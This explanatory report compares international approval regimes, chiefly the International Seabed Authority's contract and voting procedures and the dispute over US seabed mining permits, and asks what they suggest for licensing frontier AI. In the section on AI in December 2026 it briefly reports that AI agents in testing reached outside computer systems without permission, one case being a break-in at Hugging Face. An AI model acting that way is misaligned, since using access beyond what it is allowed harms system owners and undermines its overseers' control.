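# International bodies that license or pre-approve activities, and what they show for AI

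## What is prior approval by an international body, and what forms does it take?

Prior approval is a decision that an international body makes before an activity starts, and that determines whether someone has the right or the practical ability to carry it out. A company that wants to explore the mid-Pacific seabed for metals needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority. A government that plans a communications satellite notifies the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, years before launch. A manufacturer that wants to sell malaria medicine to UN agencies first lets assessors from the World Health Organization (WHO) examine its data and its factory. Any international body that gives or withholds such permission, or attaches conditions to it, is an approval body, whatever its legal form.

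### Why states seldom ask permission

International law normally leaves states to decide which activities to permit. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. A state may therefore act unless a rule that binds it forbids the act. Each state licenses the mines, factories and laboratories on its own territory. If harm crosses a border, the injured state can complain afterwards, but an international court can hear the complaint only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

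International rulings usually come after an activity is under way, as two disputes show. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in the American state of Washington. An arbitral tribunal awarded damages in 1938 and set limits on the smelter's emissions in 1941, when the plant had been running for about four decades. In the *Pulp Mills* case, Argentina and Uruguay had a joint commission for the river between them, and a treaty obliged each to inform it of major works, but Uruguay authorised two mills without doing so. The International Court of Justice found in 2010 that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform, but declined to order the removal of the mill that was already operating.

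Most well-established technical agencies also lack the power to approve activities in advance. The International Civil Aviation Organization maintains 19 annexes of technical standards. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* explains that national regulators are responsible for implementing and enforcing them. The organization does not certify airliners or license pilots. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check what states do with nuclear material, but a state does not need a licence from the agency to build a reactor.

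### Who takes the decision

A treaty party is a state, or sometimes an organisation such as the European Union, that has formally agreed to be bound by a treaty. Most treaties require ratification, an act of consent that follows signature. The parties create the organs that run the treaty. The secretariat, a permanent staff, receives applications and checks that they are complete. A technical committee of specialists assesses each application on its merits. A political organ, made up of government delegates, votes or seeks consensus.

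Where all of these exist, an application usually passes through them in that order. Seabed contracts and ozone exemptions work roughly like this, with governments making the final decision based on expert advice. But at the WHO, officials decide on a medicine without a vote by member states. The International Narcotics Control Board, whose thirteen members sit as individual experts and not as delegates, sets limits on narcotics.

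Approval bodies also differ in legal form. The literature review *International AI Institutions* distinguishes three kinds of organisation: formal intergovernmental organisations with a founding document, such as the WHO; treaty bodies and secretariats with a narrower mandate; and informal groups such as the G7. None of the approval bodies described here is an informal group. Informal groups can agree on a standard quickly, but they have no standing procedure for handling applications from outsiders.

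A refusal, in the strict sense, is a formal decision against an application. Approval bodies also postpone decisions, ask for more data or grant a smaller quantity than requested, and applicants sometimes withdraw before a decision is made. Counting these outcomes as refusals would make a body look far stricter than it is.

### Five forms of approval

The most complete form of prior approval is a contract that the body itself grants. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Seabed Authority controls mineral activities on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. An applicant submits a plan of work, which sets out the exploration or mining it intends to do. A sponsoring state vouches for the applicant and must supervise it. Once the Authority approves the plan, it becomes a contract that gives the applicant exclusive rights to a defined area.

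Registration with priority requires less of the body. A state notifies the ITU that it intends to operate a satellite system on given frequencies and orbits. The ITU checks this filing against its technical rules and the rights of earlier users, but does not judge whether the satellite is worth having. If the filing succeeds, the ITU enters it in the Master Register, its record of frequency assignments, and the entry carries a right to protection from later users.

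A quality listing has value because buyers rely on it. WHO prequalification means the WHO has found that a medicine, vaccine or test meets its standards and that UN agencies may buy it. During a health emergency, the WHO can also grant an Emergency Use Listing, which is time-limited and rests on less evidence. National regulators still decide whether patients in their countries may have a product with either listing.

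Some bodies approve an amount. Each country has a recorded yearly estimate of its need for narcotic drugs such as morphine, and this estimate caps its lawful supply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Once a chemical is banned, the parties can exempt a stated quantity where users have no adequate substitute.

Finally, states may issue the permits themselves under treaty rules. A trader who exports a protected orchid applies to a national office, which must use the tests in the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). The whaling convention of 1946 likewise lets a government permit its own nationals to kill whales for research. This is an indirect form of prior approval, since the international body sets the conditions and reviews the practice, but a national official issues the permit.

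| Regime | Who applies | Who decides | What approval confers | What refusal costs | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed minerals (Seabed Authority) | A state, or a company with a sponsoring state | The Authority's Council, on the advice of a technical committee | An exclusive contract for an area of seabed | Any title to the minerals under the convention | Any party, a year after notice; the United States never joined |
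| Satellites (ITU) | A government, for the operator | ITU staff; an elected board reviews disputed cases | Protection from interference by later users | That protection, though the satellite can still fly | Any member state, a year after notice |
| Medicines, vaccines and tests (WHO) | The manufacturer | WHO staff, with outside assessors | Eligibility for purchase by UN agencies | Sales to those agencies; national markets stay open | There is no treaty to leave; a manufacturer can withdraw its product |
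| Narcotic drugs (Narcotics Control Board) | A government, for its country | The Board's thirteen experts | Lawful supply up to the estimate | Imports above the figure the Board sets | Any party, but exporting parties must still respect the estimate for that country |
| Ozone-depleting substances (Montreal Protocol) | A government, for its users | The Meeting of the Parties, on technical advice | Production or use of a stated quantity | The use itself, unless the government breaks the treaty | Any party after its first years, with a year's notice; trade restrictions then apply |
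| Wildlife trade (CITES) | The trader | The exporting country's authority, and for the most threatened species the importing country's too | Lawful passage across the border | The shipment, which customs can seize | Any party, a year after notice; parties still require comparable papers |
| Research whaling (whaling convention) | A research body | Its own government, with review by an international scientific committee | A stated number of whales, outside the normal catch limits | The lawful catch | Any party, with about six months' notice; Japan left in 2019 |

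Every treaty in the table allows its parties to leave, but the consequences of leaving differ. A country that quits the narcotics convention still buys morphine from exporters who are bound by the estimate for that country, and a country outside the Montreal Protocol faces restrictions on its trade with members. A state that leaves the whaling convention can keep whaling in its own waters without needing anything from the remaining members.

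The consequences of refusal vary just as much. The ITU cannot prohibit a satellite launch, but without its approval other operators need not avoid interfering with the satellite's signals. The WHO cannot prohibit a sale, but its refusal can deprive a manufacturer of large buyers. For many applicants, these losses matter more than a legal ban would.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

No international body can approve or stop the training of an AI model. The question concerns above all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A training run is the computation that produces a model: thousands of specialised chips adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, until its outputs fit the training data. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. For the main phase of training a common approximation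 is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of words in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about five weeks.

The training run comes before testing, and both normally come before release. Approval could be required at any of these stages, and the choice matters. During 2026, agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models reached external computer systems without permission. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, all the incidents it describes took place in testing, before the systems reached customers. A licence required only from release would not have applied to them.

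*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed certifications and licences among the functions that an international body might perform, and found early work on standards but little oversight or certification. The UN has since gained new forums but no power to license. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives advice, and the panel's first thematic brief examined how agents in an OpenAI test had broken into the platform Hugging Face (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on AI for 15 December 2026 to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

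At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called protections against AI risks fragmented and asked states to start talks on a multilateral framework, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) added that he wanted it within a year, with independent oversight. States have not settled what a framework would contain. Proposals at the General Assembly in September ranged from global principles to a UN convention and mandatory testing, according to Regroup Playbook.

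In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel of their own, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments would use it to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne,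 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These reports describe no arrangement that gives either government, or a joint body, a say over the other's training runs.

In the United States, Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised it as a commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that companies are to monitor their models' capabilities during both training and deployment. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports. But there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and companies don't need anyone's permission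 to begin a training run.

National and regional authorities have binding powers over AI. In June, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Biometric Update, the company could not verify nationality in real time and disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. That directive restricted access to finished models. The United States also uses export licences to decide in advance which advanced chips Chinese buyers may have. This is prior approval in the full sense, but it covers an input to AI and comes from a single government.

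The European Union comes closest to an exception. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ FLOP in training, or of learning that it will. The developer does not have to wait for an answer before training, but the Commission can later request that the developer restrict the model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it, and can fine the developer for not complying.

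The United States looks unlikely to agree to anything stronger for now. Reports differ on the words Trump used at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation" of AI, while *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026) carries the press-pool version, "robust regulation". Only the first wording singles out international rules, but the second would also rule out a strong international licence.

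States resisted outside control over satellites, medicines and minerals as well, and still accepted some form of prior approval for each. Four questions help to explain how, and how well the arrangements hold:

1. Where did the body's power come from: a treaty, the money of large buyers, or something that states could not obtain alone?
2. How does it decide, from the first application to the final vote or signature, and what happens when its members cannot agree?
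3. How does it enforce its decisions against someone who starts without approval or breaks the conditions?
4. What happens on exit, when a state or company carries out the activity outside the rules, by leaving the treaty, never joining it or turning to another authority?

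## How does the International Seabed Authority decide on an application?

The International Seabed Authority is based in Kingston, Jamaica. It administers the international seabed, which the law of the sea convention calls the Area and which lies under about 54 per cent of the world's oceans. Most of the Authority's contracts cover polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt that lie loose on the sea floor at depths of 4,000 to 6,000 metres. The best-known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. The rest cover sulphides, which form around hot vents, and cobalt-rich crusts on undersea mountains.

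### A power over something nobody owned

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970, and Part XI of the 1982 convention made it binding on the parties. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and members must share the financial benefits of mining fairly. Under the convention, a miner can obtain title to the minerals only through the Authority, which acts for all humankind. Governments gave up less by agreeing to this than they would by letting an international body license mines at home, because nobody yet owned or mined the deep seabed.

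Industrial countries agreed that someone had to issue titles, but they disliked the terms. Under the 1982 text, members had to help finance the Enterprise, a mining company that would belong to the Authority, and private miners had to make their technology available to it. Production limits protected countries that mined the same metals on land. A review conference could later have changed the system without every party's consent. The United States, the United Kingdom and West Germany refused to sign the convention.

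Negotiators removed most of these obstacles in a second treaty, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). It made four main changes:

- Members no longer have to pay for the Enterprise's mines, and the Enterprise must start through joint ventures.
- The Enterprise and developing countries have to seek technology on the open market or through joint ventures.
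- The production limits and the review conference no longer apply.
- The main investors in seabed mining, and the main consumers of the metals, each vote as a separate chamber in the Council.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Any state that ratifies the convention now accepts the Agreement too, and the Agreement prevails where the two conflict. Germany and the United Kingdom joined, and the Authority now has about 170 member states, plus the European Union. The United States signed the Agreement but ratified neither treaty. The Agreement nevertheless reserves a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force, if that state wants it.

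### From application to contract

Impossible Metals Bahrain, an affiliate of a Californian start-up, applied in September 2025 to explore for nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. A private company must be a national of the member state that sponsors it, or be effectively controlled by that state or its nationals. If it is a national of one member state and controlled by another, both must sponsor it. The applicant's summary, *Application for approval of a plan of work for exploration* (International Seabed Authority, 2025), names Bahrain as sponsor and records a fee of $500,000. The company proposes two years of mapping and surveys across six blocks of seabed, then three years of sampling, engineering tests and economic studies in a smaller area.

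The six blocks total 74,761 square kilometres, roughly the size of Panama, and all lie in reserved areas. An applicant for new nodule ground normally has to describe an area big enough for two mining operations. The Authority gives the applicant one part and keeps the other for the Enterprise or for developing countries, in what Mining Technology calls a "site bank". For example, UK Seabed Resources applied on 23 May 2012, and on 26 July the Council reserved part A of its area, allocated part B to the company and approved the plan of work, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to a request for approval* (2012). The company is also one of the six contractors that contributed the area Impossible Metals now wants.

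The secretariat passes a complete application to the Legal and Technical Commission, which has 41 expert members elected by the Council. Under the Authority's nodule regulations, the Commission examines whether the applicant:

- has the money and the technical ability to carry out the plan;
- has promised to obey the rules and to accept the Authority's control;
- has met its obligations under any earlier contract.

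The plan must protect human safety and the marine environment, and must not put installations where they would obstruct major shipping lanes or intensive fishing. If the application passes these tests and nobody else holds the area, the Commission must recommend approval. It has no mandate to consider whether another exploration contract is needed.

The Commission can, however, ask questions for a long time. It reviewed the Bahraini application in February and March 2026 and sent the company further questions, which it answered on 28 May. On 24 June the company reported material changes, including an agreement to transfer shares, and said it would need some months to settle these changes, its funding and its choice of operating partner. The Commission responded by deferring the application to its first meeting of the 2027 session, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report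 of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026).

After a recommendation, the application goes to the Council, whose 36 members are governments. The Assembly, where every member state has a seat, elects the Council and sets general policy, but does not vote on individual applications. Once an application is approved, the applicant receives a 15-year contract that covers only the mineral named in the application. If the contract holder later applies to mine there, it has priority over other applicants.

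### What a sponsoring state has to do

Sponsorship by very small states became a practical problem in 2008. Two private companies, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, applied for reserved areas, sponsored by the governments of Nauru and Tonga. In 2009 both companies asked the Authority to postpone their applications. Nauru, which has about 12,000 inhabitants, feared that an accident at sea could leave it liable for far more than it could pay. In 2010, at Nauru's suggestion, the Council asked for an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of eleven judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

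The Chamber replied on 1 February 2011. Under the convention, a sponsoring state must "ensure" that its contractor complies with the rules. The judges read this as a duty of due diligence, meaning that the state must do its utmost to prevent violations but does not guarantee that none will happen. It has to pass and enforce suitable laws, and a private agreement with the company is not enough. The standard is higher for riskier activities and can rise with new scientific knowledge. The state itself must also take a precautionary approach, see that the contractor assesses environmental impacts, and let injured parties seek compensation in its courts.

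A sponsoring state is liable only if it fails in these duties and its failure causes damage. A state that has taken all the necessary measures owes nothing, even if a bankrupt contractor cannot pay for all the damage. The Chamber suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover this gap. The ruling limited Nauru's potential liability, but it did not create a lower general standard for poor countries. The judges reasoned that companies would otherwise set up in the states with the weakest rules, which would become "sponsoring States of convenience".

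In July 2011 the Council approved both applications. The two contractors are now subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm listed in New York, and are in a legal dispute with the Authority, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Parent companies have no contract of their own, and the Authority states in its published answers to common questions that it does not recognise The Metals Company as a contractor. The government of a small island must therefore supervise the local subsidiary of a foreign group that supplies the money and the expertise.

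Other contractors depend on outside partners in the same way. The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) describes how Marawa, a contractor sponsored by Kiribati, reported the end of its services agreement with DeepGreen Engineering in March 2025. Marawa asked to suspend its obligations until it found a new partner, and was still looking in January 2026. UK Seabed Resources got a new owner, Glomar Minerals, after its Norwegian parent went bankrupt. The British government confirmed that it would keep sponsoring the company, which kept both its contracts.

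These cases depend on what "effective control" means. If registration and legal supervision are enough, any member state can sponsor a foreign-owned company that sets up a local subsidiary. If ownership and finance also count, some contractors may need a second sponsor. States were still discussing the term in July 2026, and the Netherlands wanted a standard for it before the Council considered any application to mine.

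### How two votes can save an application

The Council decides most matters by consensus. If consensus fails, an ordinary decision of substance needs a two-thirds majority, and a majority in any one chamber can block it. Under the 1994 Agreement, the 36 seats fall into five groups:

- four major consumers or importers of the metals;
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining;
- four major exporters of the same metals from land;
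- six developing countries with special interests, such as island and landlocked states;
- eighteen members chosen to balance the world's regions.

Each of the first three groups is a chamber. The fourth chamber consists of the six developing countries and all the developing countries among the eighteen regional members. Developed countries in regional seats count towards the two-thirds majority but belong to no chamber.

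The Council must approve a plan of work that the Commission has recommended unless two thirds of the Council members present and voting, including a majority in each chamber, vote to reject it.

| All 36 members vote | What the Council needs | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission recommends approval | To refuse: 24 votes against, and a majority against in all four chambers | Any 13 members, or 2 in a chamber of four |
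| The Commission recommends refusal, or makes no recommendation | To approve: 24 votes in favour, and no chamber with a majority against | Any 13 members, or 3 in a chamber of four |

If 34 members vote to refuse an application but two of the four investor states vote for it, the company still gets its contract. Refusal requires a majority in the investors' chamber, where the vote is tied two to two. If two investor states abstain, one votes for and one votes against, the chamber is still tied, so a single state can save the application. The investor states may well include the applicant's own sponsor.

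A plan also counts as approved if the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days. The Council can extend the period, but only if someone proposes an extension and wins support for it. If the Council refuses a plan, the applicant can challenge the decision through the convention's dispute procedures.

This makes the Commission the main barrier to an application. It decides by a simple majority of the members who vote. Thirty members took part in its July 2026 meetings, so if all had voted, sixteen experts could have produced a recommendation that 34 governments could not overturn. The original convention made refusal even harder, because the Council could reject a recommended plan only by consensus, excluding the state behind the application. Countries with mining companies wanted protection against a political majority that might deny them access, and the 1994 text kept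 that protection in a weaker form.

### Supervision after the contract is signed

Each contractor reports every year on its work, spending and environmental studies. Three working groups of the Commission examine the reports, and the secretariat conducts a fuller review with the contractor every five years. In July 2026 the Commission considered 30 annual reports. According to the International Seabed Authority, a significant number of contractors had spent much less than planned, and some had withheld data as confidential or because they were waiting to publish it. Some had reported little on mining technology even though their contracts were nearly over.

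A contractor that performs poorly faces a year-long procedure. The Commission identifies the contractor in July and sends it questions, then reviews the answers the following March. If the Commission is still dissatisfied that July, it may name the contractor to the Council. In 2025 the Commission named three companies, which held four contracts. The Cook Islands Investment Corporation complained about the process but revised its programme, and UK Seabed Resources also made adjustments. Marawa's position had not changed a year later. Public naming therefore had some effect on companies that still had partners and money. The Council also has stronger powers, including fining a contractor and suspending or terminating its contract.

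Contractors must also give back part of their area on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can hold a vast tract cheaply for decades. According to an International Seabed Authority update of May 2026, Germany's geological institute had returned 75 per cent of its sulphide area, and South Korea had returned a third of its crust area, with another third due by March 2028. Contractors for nodules must return half of their area in total, unless it is 75,000 square kilometres or less, in which case they can keep all of it. Impossible Metals Bahrain would be exempt because its area would be 74,761 square kilometres.

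### The record of applications

On 31 January 2026 the Authority had 31 exploration contracts in force: 19 for nodules, eight for sulphides and four for crusts. A Brazilian state company held another from 2015 but later gave it up, so at least 32 plans have been approved. The seven oldest contracts, signed in 2001 and 2002, belonged to "pioneer investors" that had registered with the UN before the Authority existed. Under the 1994 Agreement their plans counted as approved once they had filed the necessary documents, so the Council had no real choice about them.

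| Outcome | Applications for new exploration contracts |
|---|---|
| Approved | At least 32, of which 7 under the special rule for pioneer investors |
| Refused | None known |
| Postponed, then approved | The Nauru and Tonga applications of 2008, approved in 2011 |
| Pending | Impossible Metals Bahrain, filed in September 2025 and deferred to 2027 |
| Stalled | An Indian application of 2024 for crusts |
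| Withdrawn | No reliable figure |

The Indian application concerns a seamount that Sri Lanka claims as part of its continental shelf. The Commission did not list the application among the new plans of work it considered in July 2026. India had filed a second application at the same time, for sulphides on the Carlsberg Ridge. The Council approved that one in July 2024, and the contract took effect in September 2025.

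The Authority's status reports cover only contracts in force. A company that gave up after difficult questions would not appear in them, so the lack of refusals does not prove that every applicant succeeded.

### Extensions

Exploration was supposed to last 15 years, after which the contractor would apply to mine. A contractor that is not ready can ask for extensions of up to five years each, as often as it needs. Under the 1994 Agreement, the Council must grant the request if the contractor has tried in good faith to meet its obligations but could not finish its preparations for reasons beyond its control. It must also grant the request if economic conditions do not justify mining. The Commission interprets the Agreement as requiring good faith in both cases.

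Contractors can easily establish these excuses. In July 2026 every applicant for an extension cited the lack of mining regulations, which the Authority has not yet adopted. The Commission told the Council that this was a general policy problem, and recommended all the applications. By a count from its contract lists and Council decisions, the Authority has granted 24 extensions: seven in 2016 and 2017, eight in 2021 and 2022, and nine in 2026. Every contract that had reached the end of its term by July 2026 has been extended. Six contracts from 2001 are now in their third extension and will run until 2031, twice as long as the treaty's drafters had planned.

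A contractor can obtain an extension even while in open dispute with the Authority. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that Nauru Ocean Resources obtained its extension in July during an inquiry into its compliance. Greenpeace questioned whether the company had acted in good faith, and Costa Rica and Chile argued that a contractor's history should count. But the Commission treats extensions and compliance as separate procedures, and many governments supported this. France, Germany and others added that the extension did not limit what the Authority could do after the inquiry.

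### Why nobody may mine yet

The Authority has not authorised any commercial mining. It adopted exploration rules for nodules in 2000, for sulphides in 2010 and for crusts in 2012. It has not adopted regulations for exploitation, which would govern commercial extraction and are the missing part of what members call the mining code.

The voting rules help explain the delay. Two states can be enough to stop the Council from rejecting an exploration application, but under the convention the Council must adopt regulations by consensus, so a single objection can delay them. Members disagree about how much miners should pay, how to share the proceeds, how far a parent company should be liable, and who should inspect operations several kilometres under water. They also lack data on the ecosystems at risk. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a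 precautionary pause by the end of July 2026. Others, including Nauru, want the rules finished soon.

The 1994 Agreement has a provision meant to stop opponents from blocking mining by never completing the rules. It lets a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract demand that the Council adopt the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan under whatever norms exist. Nauru made this demand in 2021, and the Council had not adopted the rules when the deadline passed in July 2023. Governments still dispute whether the quoted words oblige the Council to approve such a plan or allow it to refuse.

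The Council then aimed to finish in 2025 and missed that target too. In July 2026 delegates were working through the third version of a consolidated text. The Commission's list of supporting standards and guidelines had 46 items, some of them overlapping, on subjects from insurance to mine closure. Many still had no draft. Contractors have slowed their exploration, and many attribute this to the lack of mining rules.

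## What happens when a state or company goes around the Seabed Authority?

The Metals Company, the parent of two of the Authority's contractors, decided not to wait for the mining rules. In March 2025, while the Council was meeting in Kingston, the company announced that an American subsidiary, The Metals Company USA, would ask the United States for permission to mine. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, answered that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The United States disagrees, and it already had a law for such applications.

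### An American law from 1980

Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act while governments were still negotiating the law of the sea convention. Under the Act, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), an agency of the Commerce Department, can license American companies to explore the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A company also needs a commercial recovery permit to mine there. Congress claimed no sovereignty over the seabed and presented the Act as an interim arrangement until a treaty took effect for the United States. But the United States has never ratified the convention, so the Act is still in force.

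In *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, NOAA's communications director tells Alberts and Alegría that the United States regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, which a country may exercise with reasonable regard for the interests of others. On this view, a treaty cannot take that freedom away from a state that never accepted it. Opponents argue that the common heritage principle now binds every state, because almost all of them accept it and the United States voted for it in 1970. Congress anticipated this argument in the Act, which records that the United States voted for the principle expecting a later treaty to define it. No international court has settled the question.

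NOAA issued exploration licences to four groups of companies in 1984, but none of them went on to mine. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which told federal agencies to speed up seabed mining reviews, including in international waters. The Metals Company USA applied within days.

### An application for seabed already under contract

In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company with enough exploration data can apply for the licence and the permit together. The Metals Company USA filed the first such application that month. According to the company's *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance* (2026), the application increased the proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, with an estimated 619 million tonnes of wet nodules. A separate exploration application, USA-B, covers another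 122,000 square kilometres.

The US applications include seabed that the parent company's two contractors, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), hold under contract with the Authority. Applications to the United States also overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas. The African Group, China and Russia were among those that objected to this overlap in the Council in July 2026.

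NOAA first checks that an application is complete. It then decides on certification, which requires the company to show that it has the money, equipment and expertise for the work. After that, NOAA publishes a draft environmental impact statement, takes public comments, completes the statement and makes its final decision.

Some headlines have confused these stages. Despite its title, Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) describes the certification of the USA-B application, and NOAA has yet to decide on that licence. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision on its combined application by mid-December, but PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains that this decision concerns certification and that the environmental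 review would follow.

At the start of December 2026, The Metals Company USA had neither an exploration licence nor a mining permit. In May it had expected the whole process to end by March 2027. In November a senior NOAA official, Erik Noble, promised the first certification of a mining application within two months and the first permit within 12, according to amandavandyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*. On that schedule, the permit could come as late as November 2027.

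### The Council's inquiry

The Authority has no contract with The Metals Company USA, so it questioned its existing contractors instead. On 21 July 2025 the Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to look for contractors that might be breaking their obligations, including through "direct or indirect actions" outside the convention's framework. The Secretary-General sent questions to all 21 contractors in January 2026, and all replied that nothing had put them at risk of non-compliance. One of them, NORI, added that the Secretary-General had no power to make such an inquiry.

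The Commission then picked out NORI and TOML for further questions. ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), an order from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, reproduces the three that NORI received in March:

- Had it done or planned anything, directly or indirectly, that might help someone appropriate the seabed or its minerals outside the convention?
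- Had it done or planned anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights in its contract area?
- Did any of this involve sharing exploration data with outsiders?

The third question matters because NORI's sister company, not NORI itself, applied to the United States, and the Commission needs a link between the two before it can hold NORI responsible. Greenpeace told the Council that the American applications drew directly on data NORI had collected under its contract. But in April 2026 The Metals Company put a decade of biological and geochemical data into DeepData, the Authority's open repository. If the applications used only data that anyone could download, it would be harder to show that NORI had broken its contract.

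NORI had until 31 May to answer. In April it asked what procedure the Commission was following and on what legal basis. The Commission's chair replied that she could not speak for the Commission until it met again. NORI and TOML sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber on 5 June.

### What the judges ordered

These were the first lawsuits between contractors and the Authority. The companies asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry until it had ruled on their complaints. They also asked the Chamber to stop the Authority from publishing or using any findings, and from letting the inquiry affect NORI's application for a contract extension.

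Because of the suit, NORI almost lost the contract it wanted to protect. On 29 June the Chamber's president asked all parties to avoid steps that might hinder its orders. The Authority interpreted this so broadly that it advised the Commission to stop considering whether to extend NORI's contract, even though the contract would expire on 22 July. On 7 July the Commission decided to consider the extension after all, since NORI plainly wanted it.

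The Authority argued that the Chamber could not hear the case because the convention bars judges from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion. The Chamber disagreed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), the judges held that they could examine whether the Authority's procedure was fair, but would not replace its judgement about compliance with their own. They also found the Authority's promises of fair treatment too general, and considered that money could not make up for a lost chance to respond.

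On 18 July the eleven judges unanimously ordered interim measures in both cases. In NORI's case:

- The Authority must follow its legal framework, including due process, in both the inquiry and the extension procedure.
- It must clarify the inquiry's procedure and questions, so that NORI can give a meaningful answer within a reasonable time.
- Both sides must cooperate and avoid making the dispute worse.

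The judges did not suspend the inquiry or forbid the Authority to reach findings. They rejected the Authority's request that the companies pay its legal costs. They noted that a contractor has no independent title to seabed minerals, because all its rights come from the convention. That could help the Authority later, but the judges did not decide in this order whether either side broke the contract.

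Both sides welcomed parts of the orders. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions* (2026) presented them as a victory for the rule of law, while Greenpeace Canada (2026) emphasised that the judges had refused to stop the investigation. The Authority kept its power to investigate, but contractors now know they can challenge an inquiry in court as soon as the Authority asks its first questions.

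### An extension two days later

On 20 July the Council extended NORI's contract by five years from 22 July (International Seabed Authority, 2026). It applied the usual test for extensions and did not consider the inquiry.

Critics saw this as a reward for a company that was preparing to leave. Greenpeace warned the Council that companies could take a lack of consequences as permission to act unilaterally. The practical advantage to NORI's parent, The Metals Company, is considerable. A US permit would keep other American companies out of the area, while NORI's contract keeps out everyone who works through the Authority. If The Metals Company obtains the permit, it will have protection under both systems where the areas overlap. Otherwise, it can still apply to the Authority to mine.

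The contractors and most governments that spoke replied that the two procedures have different purposes. Brazil said that approval "constitutes no pronouncement whatsoever on contractors' compliance". The African Group added that the extension neither resolved the inquiry nor gave any evidence of a breach. The Authority had also formally promised the Chamber at the hearing in early July that it would keep the extension separate from the inquiry. If it had refused the extension because the inquiry was unfinished, it would have broken that promise and probably lost in court.

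This is a good reason for not punishing NORI in July, but it does not explain why the inquiry is so slow. On 24 July the Council gave the Commission until the end of the second part of its next annual session, normally in July, to provide the clarifications the judges had ordered. NORI may therefore not have to answer the three questions until the second half of 2027, by which time its sister company could have a US permit.

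As of December 2026, the Commission had announced no findings against either contractor, and the Chamber had not decided the main cases. TOML has also applied for an extension, but it was not among those granted in July. Its 15-year contract expires in January 2027, so the Council will soon face the same choice.

### Sanctions that exist on paper

The convention gives the Authority several ways to punish a breach.

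| Measure | When the Authority can use it | Known use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
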